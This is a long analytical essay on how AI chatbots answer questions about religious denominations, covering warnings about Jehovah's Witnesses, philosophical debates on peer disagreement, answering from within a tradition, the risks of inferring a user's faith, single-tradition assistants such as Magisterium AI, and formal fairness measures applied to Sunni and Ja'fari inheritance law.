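| Talk to former members and look hard before committing | Advice | Whether it helps this user |

The dates are mostly right. Charles Taze Russell, whose Bible Students became the Jehovah's Witnesses, expected the world's governments to fall by 1914. His successor, Joseph Rutherford, told readers in 1920 to expect Abraham, Isaac and Jacob to return to life in 1925. The case of 1975 is weaker, because Witness publications encouraged hopes for that year without firmly predicting the end. In 1980 *The Watchtower* acknowledged that they had helped raise those hopes. The Witnesses admit to mistaken dates but say they never claimed to be inspired prophets,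 so they would accept much of this history but reject the phrase "failed prophecies".

The Witnesses' own rules on shunning support much of what Claude wrote. In an older FAQ answer, Jehovah's Witnesses stated that a baptised member who keeps breaking the Bible's moral code and does not repent "will be shunned or disfellowshipped", but that they do not shun members who merely drift away. Bitter Winter's *Jehovah's Witnesses and Shunning. 6. Why Shunning Should Be Respected*, which defends the practice, confirms that they do shun those who formally renounce the faith.

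Jehovah's Witnesses now refer to people "removed from the congregation", who may still attend meetings. If they share a home with Witnesses, normal family life continues. RE:ONLINE's *Rules and ethical guidelines*, written for religious education, describes a stricter rule that members may not offer "even a greeting". The Witnesses relaxed that rule in 2024 to allow a brief greeting at meetings.

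Claude's warning about families is therefore accurate, but it applies less directly to this user than to someone born into the group. Jewish relatives who never join would have no reason to follow the Witnesses' rule. A convert who later left would risk losing friends from the congregation and any relatives who had joined. The printed passages do not explain this difference.

The losses can still be large. *Experiencing religious shunning* (Grendele, Bapir-Tardy and Flax, 2023) describes a tight-knit community whose members often share hobbies and sometimes businesses, and have only superficial dealings with outsiders. Someone who leaves can lose most of their social life at once. *Listening to the Voices of the Shunned* (Eshun, Agyekum and Asamoah, 2025) covers 19 former members in Ghana who had been shunned, found through snowball sampling, in which participants lead researchers to other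 participants. Such a sample can show how shunning harms people, but not how many leavers it harms, so it can't support Claude's use of "consistently".

Defenders of the Witnesses object to relying on former members at all. In *Jehovah's Witnesses and Shunning*, Introvigne (2024) attributes part of the criticism to anti-cult campaigners and to states such as Russia that have banned the group. According to Bitter Winter, which Introvigne edits, most former members do not become militant opponents, and the accounts of those who do are "obviously biased". This is a fair objection to basing an answer on activists' accounts, but it does not apply to the Witnesses' published rules and is weaker against surveys that do not recruit through networks of former members.

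Christopher Scheitle and Amy Adamczyk used one such survey of Americans in *High-Cost Religion, Religious Switching, and Health* (2010). People who had left strict groups such as the Witnesses and the Latter-day Saints reported worse health than people who had left other religions. People who stayed in the strict groups reported better health than those who stayed in other religions. The survey can't show that leaving caused the poor health, since ill people may be more likely to leave. But it suggests that membership has benefits as well as drawbacks, and the passages from Claude's reply mention only drawbacks.

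The two descriptions are harder to defend. Researchers have no agreed threshold for "high control", and a strict monastery might meet many of the proposed criteria. A model can describe the group's specific rules instead of using the label. "Essentially worthless" is unfair. The Witnesses teach that the Christian congregation replaced Israel as God's people, as many churches long taught, but they also revere the Hebrew Bible as God's word.

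Asking former members about their experience is sensible. When an agnostic was drawn to the Latter-day Saints, Claude recommended speaking to both devoted and former members. The printed passages from the reply about the Witnesses mention only former members.

A gentler reply can also fail the user. DeepSeek Chat v3.1 suggested that a Catholic drawn to the Jehovah's Witnesses speak with spiritual advisors, and expressed hope that "whatever path you choose" would bring peace. The printed passages contain no warning about shunning. If the full reply has none either, the user could be baptised without learning that members who leave may be shunned. This risk is the strongest reason to prefer Claude's approach, despite its overstatements.

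### Warnings that go out of date

Claude also told an agnostic and a Buddhist drawn to the Witnesses that refusing blood transfusions had caused deaths, which medical research supports. In 2002 Jeffrey Carson and colleagues reported on 300 surgical patients who had declined blood for religious reasons and whose haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen, had fallen to 8 grams per decilitre or less. None of those with levels just below 8 died, but about a third of those between 4.1 and 5 did. But many operations are safe without donated blood. A 2012 study at the Cleveland Clinic found that Witnesses did at least as well after heart surgery as similar patients who had received transfusions.

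The rule has since changed twice. In March 2026 the Witnesses' governing body allowed members to store their own blood for later use, according to AABB's *Jehovah’s Witnesses to Permit Autologous Blood Transfusion* (2026). The larger change came on 18 September, when the organisation let members decide by conscience whether to accept another person's red cells, white cells, plasma or platelets (Jehovah’s Witnesses, *Each Witness Now Decides Whether to Accept or Donate Main Blood Components*). It still refuses transfusions of whole blood. The critic Mehta (2026) points out in *Jehovah’s Witnesses just gutted their deadly blood transfusion policy* that most patients receive components rather than whole blood, so the new rule permits nearly every transfusion that hospitals normally give.

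Claude's statement about past deaths remains true. But a model that now tells a user "Witnesses can't have transfusions" is wrong, and its answer could lead a doctor not to offer blood to a patient who would accept it. Even official sources can mislead a model. AJWRB, a group that campaigns to reform the policy, reported in *Jehovah's Witness Blood Policy 2026* (2026) that on 20 September some pages for doctors on the Witnesses' website still gave the old rules. A model should therefore look up such a rule before warning about it, or at least give the date of its information.

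### When informed people disagree

Some people would go further and let a model say which church's doctrine is true. Others would reply that nobody should be confident when equally informed people disagree. Philosophers have debated how to respond to such disagreement for about two decades.

In David Christensen's best-known example, from 2007, two friends work out their shares of a restaurant bill in their heads. One gets $43 and the other $45. They are equally good at arithmetic, and neither is tired or drunk. Christensen argues that each should become much less confident in their own answer and take the other's about as seriously.

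Adam Elga's *Reflection and disagreement* (2007) develops this into the equal weight view. Suppose that before doing the sum, you thought you and your friend would be equally likely to be right if you disagreed. Once you do disagree, you should still think so, and be 50% confident in your answer. If you instead gave yourself 70% every time you disagreed, you would eventually conclude that you were the better calculator without ever having checked an answer, which Elga considers absurd.

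Thomas Kelly objected in 2005 that the equal weight view ignores who reasoned well. Suppose the evidence supports 20% confidence in some claim. You read it correctly and arrive at 20%, but your friend misreads it and arrives at 80%. Under the equal weight view, you should both move to 50%, although only your friend made a mistake. Kelly thought you could stay at 20%. In *Peer Disagreement and Higher-Order Evidence*, Kelly (2010) took the more moderate position that your friend's opinion counts as evidence alongside the original evidence.

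Elga's and Christensen's view seems to favour a model that stays undecided between Catholics and Baptists, while Kelly's seems to let a model with the better reasoning take a side. But the debate centres on people who share their evidence and are equally good at judging it. The friends in the restaurant have the same bill and accept the same arithmetic. Catholics and Baptists disagree about what counts as evidence about the pope. Catholics rely on church councils and tradition as well as the Bible, while Baptists accept only the Bible as the final authority. To decide which of them is the better judge, a model would first have to decide which authorities count, which is a large part of their disagreement.

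Elga makes a similar point about abortion. Opponents usually disagree about so many related moral and factual questions that, once these are set aside, neither has any basis for rating the other as equally reliable. Elga therefore denies that the equal weight view requires people to suspend judgement on everything their clever friends dispute. By the same reasoning, disagreement between churches doesn't by itself oblige anyone to be neutral, but it also doesn't show that a model is qualified to pick the true church.

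The debate applies better to questions on which the denominations share evidence. Some Bibles include words at 1 John 5:7 stating that the Father, the Word and the Holy Ghost are one. Catholics and Baptists believe in the Trinity and Jehovah's Witnesses reject it, but scholars on all sides can examine the Greek manuscripts, and most agree that the words are a later addition. A model can report this without taking a position on the Trinity.

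### One standard for every church

Defenders of even treatment can accept true warnings if a model applies one standard to every group. Israelsen and colleagues tell AI companies that "inconsistency itself may be the problem worth addressing". Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) adds another reason for a common standard, which is that many people send Claude similar messages, so its decisions are "more like policies than individual choices". A policy of warning would-be members about how hard it is to leave should cover every group that makes leaving hard.

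Applying this view requires care with the facts. Watchtower Documents' *Harsh Shunning Practices* (2014), by critics of Jehovah's Witnesses, also accuses the Amish, Latter-day Saints and Baha'is of extreme shunning, but the three groups' practices differ. Many Amish communities shun baptised members who break their vows. Baha'is cut off people who challenge the faith's line of leadership, but not those who simply leave. The Latter-day Saints have no general rule requiring members to shun people who leave, although some families do. A model that gave the same warning about all three for the sake of consistency would be inaccurate.

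Researchers could test for a single standard by checking whether a model mentions the same kind of documented harm as readily for large churches as for small ones. A good starting point would be child sexual abuse, using the findings of Australia's Royal Commission into Institutional Responses to Child Sexual Abuse, which investigated several churches and reported in 2017. It found that the Jehovah's Witnesses held files on 1,006 members accused of abuse since 1950 and had not reported any of them to the police, and that 4,444 people had made claims of abuse to Catholic authorities between 1980 and 2015. Both churches therefore have a record that a model could mention, but the figures do not show which record is worse, because they count different things and Australia has far more Catholics than Witnesses.

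The researchers would then tell the model, say, 100 times that a user feels drawn to the Witnesses and 100 times that a user feels drawn to Catholicism, and count how often it mentions the group's handling of abuse. If it did so in 80 replies about the Witnesses and 20 about Catholicism, the 60-point gap would far exceed the margin of error of about 11 points, and the company would have to justify the difference or correct it. The researchers should publish both rates as well as the gap, since a model that never warned anyone would also have no gap.

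Comparing different harms is less reliable. The Jehovah's Witnesses' rules on shunning apply to every baptised member who renounces the faith, whereas most Catholics never experience abuse by a priest, so a model could reasonably mention shunning to would-be Witnesses more often than abuse to would-be Catholics.

No published study appears to have tested whether a model volunteers the same warning about different churches. *When AI Is Your Pastor* comes close in one respect, because it penalises replies that miss a need for emergency help or use theology to discourage someone from reporting abuse, but it concerns users who are already in trouble.

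The data from the conversion study could be used to start testing this, since they include 260 replies to users drawn to each group. The paper includes only a few full replies, which do not settle the question. Grok 4.20 strongly encouraged a Buddhist drawn to Catholicism, recommended finding "a good, sane Catholic priest", and did not mention abuse. Claude told an agnostic drawn to the Latter-day Saints that leaving had serious social consequences, so the Jehovah's Witnesses are not the only group it warns about leaving.

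### Facts, reports of doctrine and judgements of truth

A workable rule is to treat three kinds of statement differently. For empirical claims, such as whether a patient can die from refusing a blood transfusion or how old the Earth is, a model should follow the evidence even if a denomination disagrees. For reports of doctrine, such as what Jehovah's Witnesses now teach about platelets, it should rely on the group's own current statements. If the question is which doctrine is true, it should describe who holds each view and why, without choosing between them. Courts in the United States likewise do not rule on which side of a church dispute has the correct doctrine.

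A critic who speaks of the Jehovah's Witnesses' "failed prophecy" of 1925 reports what they taught, states that the predicted event did not happen, and often implies that God does not guide them. A model can confirm the first two points and attribute the last to the critic.

Other doctrines only appear to make empirical claims. Catholic doctrine holds that consecration changes the bread's substance but not its outward properties, so Catholics already expect that a chemist who tested a consecrated wafer would find bread. That result gives a model no grounds for calling the doctrine false. Geologists can, however, test the claim that the Earth is only thousands of years old, and the evidence puts the Earth's age at about 4.5 billion years.

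The dispute over who should have succeeded Muhammad is harder to divide into matters of fact and matters of judgement. Sunnis and Shias both record Muhammad's words about Ali at Ghadir Khumm, so a model can report them as fact. It can also describe what historians and linguists know about the meaning of *mawla* in seventh-century Arabic. But whether the words gave Ali the right to lead all Muslims also depends on which reports a reader trusts and what authority the reader gives the Imams. On that question, the model should give each side's reasons and let the reader judge.

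## The view that a model should answer from within a tradition

Answers that give each side's reasons are long, and many people who ask about a doctrine want one religion's own explanation of it. Michael Graham proposed principled pluralism for these users in The Gospel Coalition's *My Manifesto on AI and Religion*. Under this approach, a model answers a core question from within the tradition the user asked about, identifies the answer as coming from that tradition, and offers other perspectives.

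### Graham's answer about the resurrection

Graham's example is "Did Jesus rise from the dead?", and he rejects two common ways of answering it. In the first, the model weighs the evidence in its training text and says whether the claim is true. He writes that Christians might welcome a yes, until the same method led a model to say that Muhammad or Joseph Smith, the founder of the Latter-day Saint movement, was probably a true prophet.

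In the second, the model lists what Christians, Muslims, Jews and sceptics each believe. The Gospel Coalition found this style in GPT-4o and in Gemini 2.5 Flash, which sometimes put Baha'i and Druze views alongside the Christian one. Graham objects that such lists give each view too few words for a proper explanation, and that their layout makes all the views look about equally strong.

In his own version, the model first tells the user that it is answering from the perspective of "adherents of the historic Christian faith". It then sets out in several hundred words the arguments for the resurrection that Christians share, including their replies to sceptics. It ends by offering to continue from the perspective of another religion or a sceptic.

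Graham wants every religion to be able to answer objections in this way when someone asks about it, so the treatment is even across many conversations rather than within each answer. A sceptic will still find an answer about Christianity one-sided, because Christians get to answer objections that sceptics never get to raise. The opening label is therefore very important, since a reader who copies only the middle paragraphs has a case for the resurrection with no sign of whose case it is.

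Graham limits the method to basic questions on which a religion has "strong agreement". On other questions, he would have the model say that views vary within the religion and summarise each one.

### Where denominations strain the rule

The method works well for the resurrection. Catholics, Orthodox Christians and most Protestants accept the Nicene Creed, which states that Jesus rose on the third day, so one answer can represent nearly all of them. Graham's phrase "universally held" is slightly too strong, because Jehovah's Witnesses teach that God raised Jesus as a spirit, without his human body, and some liberal Protestants read the story as symbolic.

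Infant baptism is a harder case. Catholics, Orthodox Christians, Lutherans, Anglicans, Methodists and Presbyterians baptise babies, while Baptists and most Pentecostals baptise only people who can profess faith for themselves. By Graham's rule, a model should summarise these views, and a good summary would include the reasons for them. Catholics hold that baptism frees a child from original sin, the fallen state that everyone inherits, so parents shouldn't delay it. Presbyterians see baptism as the sign of belonging to God's people, as circumcision was for Israelite boys. Baptists argue that the New Testament never describes the baptism of a baby, and that the "households" baptised in the Book of Acts may not have included any babies.

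This is a list of all sides, so both of Graham's complaints about such lists apply. It covers three traditions in the space of one, and a Catholic may feel that the layout makes the Baptist view look as strong as the Catholic one. Denominations divide over questions without strong agreement, so a model following the rule fully explains what Catholics and Baptists have in common but only summarizes the beliefs that distinguish them.

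Graham's reasoning could also apply to denominations. If a user asks "Why don't Baptists baptise babies?", a model could first say that it will answer from a Baptist perspective, then give the full Baptist case and offer the Catholic one afterwards. This approach is harder to apply when a question names no denomination.

Someone also has to decide which beliefs count as agreed. In its 2025 benchmark, The Gospel Coalition recommended answering questions about a religion from "the consensus of its adherents". If that means a head count, the largest branch's view prevails. Catholics and Orthodox Christians alone make up about 60% of Christians, so a simple majority would make support for infant baptism the Christian position. Even an 80% threshold would make it the Islamic position that Abu Bakr was Muhammad's rightful successor, since about nine in ten Muslims are Sunni. The Gospel Coalition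 complains in the same benchmark that language models "mistake the common for the true and the frequent for the valid", and a Shia Muslim could make the same complaint about a head count.

A better test is whether each main branch teaches the belief. Among Muslims, the oneness of God passes this test, but Abu Bakr's right to lead does not. The drawback is that a single branch on the list can disqualify a belief the others share. If the list of Christian branches includes Jehovah's Witnesses, the Trinity fails the test because they reject it.

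Graham also wants AI companies to work with each religion's scholars on training material, including glossaries, because a word such as "atonement" means different things in different religions. Denominations need the same care because they can also use the same word differently. To a Sunni, an imam is usually the person who leads the prayer, but for most Shia the Imams are Ali and eleven of his descendants.

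### Learning the user's denomination

A more ambitious version of the view has the model answer from the user's own denomination, so that a Baptist parent gets the Baptist answer. Some believers want this. The founder of True Catholic AI, who is building a test of how faithfully models handle Catholic doctrine, complains that chatbots explain the Catholic belief about Communion and then add that many Protestants see it as symbolic. "That's not an answer," he writes. "That's a dodge." His complaint is understandable, but the chatbots had no information showing that the user was Catholic.

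The simplest way for a model to learn which tradition to answer from is for the user to say so. In *Benchmark Chrétien de l'IA 2026*, Graham and Noble (2026) put ethical questions to 46 models with and without a phrase such as "in Christianity". One question was whether adultery is wrong if one's spouse fully agrees to it. The average score for Christian ethics rose from 2.3 out of 5 to 3.9 when the question mentioned Christianity.

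Those words name a whole religion, and naming a branch may help less. The models that Atif and colleagues tested often got a school's ruling wrong even when the question named the school. The *Multi-model Interreligious Roleplay Archive* (2026), from the University of Bremen research centre ZeMKI, provides some material for a broader check. It contains 960 answers from four models, each given in the role of one of 12 theological personas, six Christian and six Muslim.

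Relying on users to say which tradition they follow also fails some of the people who most need help. A recent convert who asks where to put their hands in prayer may not know that there are schools to choose from.

The model can instead ask users which tradition they follow. Human services such as SeekersGuidance, an online Islamic teaching organisation, already do this. Its question form lets people choose a school of Islamic law, as Faraz Rabbani mentions in *Can I Rely on ChatGPT for Islamic Guidance?* A chatbot needs to ask only when the answer depends on the user's tradition. Muslims differ on where to place the hands in prayer but agree on facing Mecca, so a question about direction needs no follow-up. The chatbot can also answer first, labelling each posture with its school and inviting users to name their community if they want more detail, so that nobody has to reveal their tradition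 to get help.

The last option is to infer the denomination from the user's language, country or past conversations. The Gospel Coalition quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, predicting that everyone will use the same underlying model, with added context that makes it behave in the "personalized ways" they or their community want. The organisation finds this alarming, because people may mistake an answer for objective guidance when the AI is working "like a mirror". So the main promoters of answering from within a tradition are wary of tailoring, and want the question to determine the tradition rather than the user's identity.

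### The risks of guessing

If a model assumes that users belong to the largest denomination in their country, it will be right about as often as that denomination's share of the population, and all its errors will affect people outside that denomination. Roughly 60% to 65% of Iraqis are Shia, so a model that assumes an Iraqi is Shia will be wrong roughly 35% to 40% of the time. Among Christians in Germany, where Catholics and Protestants are close in number, the same approach would be right only a little more than half the time. Language is no better a guide, since Arabic is spoken in mostly Sunni Egypt and in the mostly Shia south of Iraq. Yet some of the models that Maheshwari and colleagues tested changed their answers sharply when the user named a country.

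A tool that has to guess can at least disclose the guess so that the user can correct it. *Fanar-Sadiq* (Abbas, Ouzzani and colleagues, 2026) describes a Qatari assistant for questions about Islam that people have used about 1.9 million times. When the assistant can't determine a user's location, it gives prayer times for Doha and tells the user it has done so.

The same assistant also has a less visible default. It supports four methods of calculating prayer times, but not the one used by Shia institutes in Qom, Iran's main centre of religious learning. Ja'fari jurists generally place the sunset prayer and the end of the daily Ramadan fast some minutes after sunset, when the redness has left the eastern sky. A Shia user who followed the assistant's timetable could break the fast too early.

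Guessing a user's denomination can also expose something they have kept private. European Union law treats religious belief as sensitive data, and the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that information which reveals a sensitive fact indirectly gets the same protection. A chatbot that infers a user is Ahmadi and saves the inference has created a record of it. In Pakistan, Ahmadis who present themselves as Muslims face up to three years in prison. The answer itself can also reveal a user's affiliation, if a relative sees on the user's phone a Ja'fari ruling in reply to a question that mentioned no school.

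Guessing a user's denomination from their country also helps governments that promote one denomination. Malaysia's national fatwa committee decided in 1996 that Muslims there should follow only Sunni teaching, and several Malaysian states restrict the spread of Shia doctrine. A model that gives every Malaysian the Sunni answer extends that policy to people who may have few other ways to learn what Shia believe.

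These risks outweigh the convenience of not asking the user a question. A cue in the user's question itself, such as a mention of the clay tablet that many Shia use in prayer, is a much safer guide to the user's tradition than an address, because it bears directly on what the user wants to know.

### Assistants built for one tradition

Users can choose an assistant built for one tradition, so that the model doesn't have to guess which tradition to answer from. Magisterium AI, which the company Longbeard launched in 2023, answers from Catholic documents and is named after the Church's teaching authority. Its founder, Matthew Sanders, accepts that "The AI is not the Magisterium", as Catholic Stand's *“Magisterium” is a Library and a Catholic ChatGPT* reports.

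Other tools have similar limits. The table compares five of them, drawing on the *Magisterium AI FAQ* from Hallow (a prayer app that includes the tool), Quran Chat's *Disclaimer*, Islamify.ai's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the paper by Abbas and colleagues, and MuslimMatters' *Faith and Algorithms* (2025), which profiles Ansari Chat.

| Assistant | What it covers or draws on | What it is not for |
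|---|---|---|
| Magisterium AI | Church documents, Scripture and the writings of saints | Spiritual or moral direction |
| Fanar-Sadiq | Quran, hadith and legal texts, with Sunni calculators for inheritance and alms | Binding fatwas (rulings for a particular case) |
| Ansari Chat | Quran, hadith and encyclopedias of Islamic law | Complex personal rulings |
| Islamify.ai | Quran, Sunnah, commentaries and the four schools | Replacing a mufti, imam or scholar |
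| Quran Chat | The Quran and Islamic teachings | Fatwas, or settling scholarly disagreement |

Choosing one of these tools doesn't always settle which denomination the answers come from. Islamify.ai's makers offer it for "questions about Islam", but it draws on the four Sunni schools. A Shia user who takes the description at face value will get Sunni answers presented as Islam's, the same problem as when a model writes "Islam says" without naming a denomination.

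The label can matter a great deal in inheritance cases. Suppose a man dies leaving one daughter and one brother. Under Sunni law, the daughter takes half of the estate and the brother takes the rest. Under Ja'fari law, the daughter takes everything, because the dead person's children exclude siblings from inheriting. Abbas and colleagues state in their paper that Fanar-Sadiq's calculator follows Sunni law, and users need to see this stated just as plainly.

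The calculator handles some disputes among Sunnis better, by showing the Hanafi school's result beside the majority's. For example, if a man leaves only a grandfather and a brother, Hanafis give the grandfather everything, while the other three schools give each half.

The Shia seminary in Qom has partnered with the city's leading AI research centre, according to CSIS's *Chat GPMufti*. In some Christian products, the church that installs an assistant sets the assistant's denomination. *The Ghost(writer) in the Machine*, from five4faith, reports that Gloo, which sells AI to churches, has a system that can take in a church's statement of faith at sign-up. Letting the church decide is reasonable on its own website, where visitors know whose teaching they are getting.

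An official-sounding name can also make an outdated answer look authoritative. In *Catholic chat bot*, a Catholic News Service reporter asked Magisterium AI in 2024 whether a priest can bless people in a same-sex relationship, and it answered "no." The Vatican had permitted short, informal blessings of that kind a few months earlier.

### Leaving rulings to qualified people

Some religious authorities think a model should inform people but never rule on their cases. Egypt's fatwa authority, Dar al-Ifta, declared in *Using AI applications to obtain fatwas* that relying on AI for a fatwa is impermissible. Its reasons include that AI answers contain errors and that current applications can't weigh the time, place and circumstances of each case. Dar al-Ifta has a stake in the matter because it issues fatwas itself, but its argument can be judged separately from that interest.

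In *Resolving Family Issues*, Egypt's Grand Mufti, Nazir ‘Ayyad, accepts that AI can help people find sources, compare scholarly opinions and prepare questions for a scholar. But he warns that it may overlook a difference between schools, or combine opinions into a conclusion that no qualified scholar would endorse. He worries most about families, because someone who is told by an AI that their divorce is effective may act on it at once.

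Suppose a Muslim husband says "I divorce you" three times in one angry moment. Most jurists in the four Sunni schools have counted this as three divorces, which he cannot revoke. Egyptian law has counted it as one since 1929. Ja'fari jurists don't recognise a divorce without two witnesses. A model could report all of this correctly and the couple still wouldn't know whether they were still married. A mufti would ask exactly what he said, how angry he was, whether he had divorced her before, and which country's law applies.

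Atif and colleagues distinguish rulings, which are the established positions of a school, from fatwas, which address a particular case. A model can report a ruling and refer the user to a scholar for a fatwa.

The religious authority a model should refer a user to depends on the user's denomination. A model that tells a Shia user to "ask your local imam" may send them to a Sunni mosque, although many Shia follow the rulings of a senior jurist whose office answers questions online. Advice to consult an authority also suits some denominations better than others. A Baptist pastor can advise but doesn't issue binding rulings, and many Quaker meetings have no clergy.

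Models now seem to send people to clergy too rarely. Axios quotes David Wingate, who helped test how often models mention religion, as saying that models suggest taking life's problems to family, friends or a therapist, but not to clergy of any faith.

Catholics disagree about whether an assistant helps with this or hinders it. Lily Abadal argued in Public Discourse (2025) that truth matters "not only as content but as encounter", and that a tool can supply correct statements while eroding good habits. Sanders (2025), in *In Defense of Catholic AI*, replied that most people online are choosing between Magisterium AI and a secular model, not between Magisterium AI and a priest. He calls his product an "off-ramp" that directs users to their parish, the sacraments and a spiritual director. He is probably right about the alternatives, but he gives no figures on how many users go on to a parish.

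Referral works best when the model also answers the question. *Most pastors wary of AI misinterpreting Scripture, polling finds*, by Mbah, describes a Barna survey in which most American pastors worried that AI would misinterpret the Bible, but most did not want it to avoid difficult theological questions. Telling a model to decline when unsure is also unreliable, because how often models abstained varied widely by language in tests by Atif and colleagues.

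### Does tailoring hide disagreement?

People who hear only their own denomination's answer may never learn that others exist, so they won't know to ask about them. A preprint, *THE FELLOWSHIP OF THY LLMs* (2026), gives some evidence that models don't mention such disagreements unless asked. The study put the same questions about 1 Corinthians 6–7, a passage on sex and marriage, to six AI platforms. By default, all six resolved every ambiguous term in favour of one tradition of interpretation, and they argued for another reading only when prompted to. The preprint also rates the second reading as more rigorous, a judgement that other readers of Paul may not share.

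One reply is that religious teachers answer from within a tradition every day. A Hanafi teacher who gives a Hanafi student the Hanafi rule isn't concealing anything. This is a good defence when the student chose the teacher, so it covers users who name their school or pick a Catholic assistant, but not users whose denomination the model guessed.

Another reply is that users can always ask for more. Graham's closing paragraph invites them to, and Hijrah (2026) advises Muslims to ask ChatGPT for the major scholarly positions and the schools that hold them. But an offer of "some other perspective" doesn't tell a reader that Muslims disagree about this particular point. A model can say so in one sentence: "This is the Hanafi position; other schools place the hands differently, and most Shia leave their arms at their sides." The founder of True Catholic AI might call even that a dodge, but it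 comes after a complete answer in the school's own terms, so a user who wanted only that answer loses very little.

Tailoring an answer to the user's church can also hide disagreement within that church and mislead the user about what it has decided. Phyllis Zagano, a longtime scholar of women deacons, objected in the National Catholic Reporter in November 2025 that Magisterium AI said the Church "definitively teaches" that women cannot be ordained as deacons, while Catholics were still officially discussing the question. The following month the Vatican published a commission's report that opposed ordaining them but said its judgement was not definitive.

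The extra sentence matters most when the user has to act together with someone from another denomination. Suppose a Catholic man with a Baptist wife asks when they should have their baby baptised, and the chatbot's saved memory includes only that he is Catholic. Under Catholic law, parents should arrange baptism within the first few weeks, so that answer is correct within his tradition. But it omits that his wife's church would not baptise the baby at all, which the couple will have to discuss.

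## Which measure of fairness suits a disagreement about doctrine

Researchers in machine learning have proposed formal measures of fairness, which could help decide how a model should answer when it doesn't know a user's denomination. They designed most of them for programs that make decisions about people, such as whether to grant a loan. A lender can eventually check whether a borrower repaid, but a disagreement about doctrine may have no such fact to check, or a different one for each denomination.

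### One question, two answers

In the earlier case, a man leaves one daughter and one brother. The daughter gets half of the estate under Sunni law and all of it under Ja'fari law. Suppose that 85% of the people who ask a chatbot for her share are Sunni and 15% are Shia. The chatbot has no information about which branch a user belongs to, and it gives a single answer without identifying the law behind it. The answer serves a user if it matches the law of that user's branch.

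If the chatbot gives the Sunni answer with probability q, it serves Sunnis at rate q and Shia at rate 1 − q. Across all users, the rate is:

0.85q + 0.15(1 − q) = 0.15 + 0.7q

| Rule | q | Sunnis served | Shia served | All users served |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always give the majority's answer | 1 | 100% | 0% | 85% |
| Match the population | 0.85 | 85% | 15% | 74.5% |
| Serve both branches at the same rate | 0.5 | 50% | 50% | 50% |

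The share of all users who get their own branch's law rises with q, so a developer who only wants to serve as many users as possible will always give the majority's answer and never serve a Shia user. Giving each branch's answer in proportion to its share of users gives the wrong law to 255 users in every 1,000, compared with 150 under the majority rule and 500 when both branches are served at the same rate.

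### Demographic parity

Demographic parity, also called statistical parity, requires that a decision not depend on group membership. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, write it as:

Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1)

Ŷ is the decision (1 if the lender grants the loan) and A is the person's group. Both groups must get loans at the same rate.

Parity requires different things of a chatbot depending on what counts as the decision. If the decision is the answer "half", a chatbot that doesn't know its users' branches satisfies parity at any value of q, even if it always says "half", because Sunnis and Shia hear that answer equally often. If the decision is whether users get their own branch's answer, parity requires q = 0.5. Abdelaal and colleagues apply a similar rule to the four Sunni schools when they define an unbiased model as one that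 chooses each school's ruling 25% of the time. On a question with four different rulings, such a model would give users their own school's ruling only a quarter of the time.

One of the two flaws that Hardt and his co-authors describe in demographic parity is that a lender can satisfy it by approving qualified applicants from one group and unqualified applicants from the other. This can happen without ill will when the lender has little data on the second group. Similarly, a chatbot could cite Ja'fari law as often as Sunni law but usually get Ja'fari law wrong.

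Parity can also rule out a perfect predictor. A chatbot that was given each user's branch and always returned the correct share would answer "half" to every Sunni and to no Shia, which is the largest possible violation of parity in the answers.

### Equal error rates

Hardt and his co-authors proposed a replacement called equalized odds:

Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = y) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = y), for y = 0 and y = 1

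Y is the true outcome, such as whether the borrower would repay. Among people who would repay, every group must have the same chance of getting a loan. The same must hold among people who would default, so a perfect predictor always meets both conditions.

This measure needs a correct label, and the inheritance question has no suitable one. If the label Y is the daughter's share under the user's own law, every Sunni has one value of Y and every Shia has the other, so there are no Sunnis and Shia with the same Y to compare. Researchers could use one branch's law as the label for everyone, but they would then be deciding which branch is right.

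When schools disagree, researchers can still compare a model's accuracy on each one by naming the school in the question. Sunni and Shia scholars can both look up the answer to "What does the daughter inherit under Ja'fari law?", for example. Atif and colleagues used this method and found GPT-4o less accurate on Maliki law than on Hanafi law.

Results from Abdelaal and colleagues suggest that better models may have smaller gaps in accuracy between schools. On multiple-choice questions that named a Sunni school, GPT-4o's accuracy ranged from 76% to 84% across the four schools, while Gemini 3 Flash's ranged from 87% to 92%. With roughly 200 questions per school, a gap of 5 points is within the margin of error. Hardt and colleagues point out that their measure becomes easier to satisfy as a predictor becomes more accurate.

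The survey *Fairness in Large Language Models* (2024) points out more generally that group measures rely on clear labels, which free text lacks. It describes group fairness in language models as keeping biased associations out of word embeddings, the lists of numbers a model uses to represent words. That could help with insults, but it would not reveal that a model gave the wrong inheritance share.

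### Calibration

Calibration applies to stated probabilities. If a program gives some defendants a 70% chance of reoffending, about 70% of them should reoffend, whichever group they belong to. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, writes this for black (b) and white (w) defendants as:

P(Y = 1 | S = s, R = b) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, R = w)

S is the risk score, R is the defendant's race and Y is 1 if the defendant reoffends.

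A chatbot might tell everyone there is an 85% chance that their own law gives the daughter half. That estimate is well calibrated for users as a whole, but it is calibrated for neither Sunnis nor Shia, because the daughter gets half under Sunni law and not under Shia law.

Calibration works better when the question names a school of law. A model's answers given with 90% confidence should be right about 90% of the time, on Ja'fari law as well as on Hanafi law. A model that was equally confident on both but less accurate on Ja'fari law would fail this test. Researchers can't test calibration on the claim that Ali was probably the rightful successor to Muhammad, because there is no agreed correct answer to score it against.

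### Individual fairness

Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, compare people instead of groups. They require similar people to receive similar treatment:

D(Mx, My) ≤ d(x, y)

Here d(x, y) is how much two people, x and y, differ for the task, from 0 to 1. Mx and My are the probabilities of each outcome for the two people, and D measures how far apart those probabilities are. Suppose a Baptist and a Methodist who each want a sermon differ by 0.1. If a chatbot agrees to write the Baptist's sermon 95% of the time, it must agree to write the Methodist's at least 85% of the time.

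For doctrine, what the rule requires depends almost entirely on d, the measured difference between two people. If one person has said he is Sunni and another that he is Shia, and both ask the same inheritance question, the chatbot must treat them identically if d is 0, but the rule allows any difference in treatment if their schools make d equal to 1.

Dwork and her co-authors want the similarity metric d to reflect the truth or, failing that, society's best approximation of it. They also show that ignoring group membership can cause errors. In their example, the most talented students in one culture study engineering, while in another they study finance. A recruiter who ignores culture and looks for finance graduates everywhere will choose the wrong people from the first culture. A chatbot makes the same kind of error when it disregards a user's stated school of religious thought.

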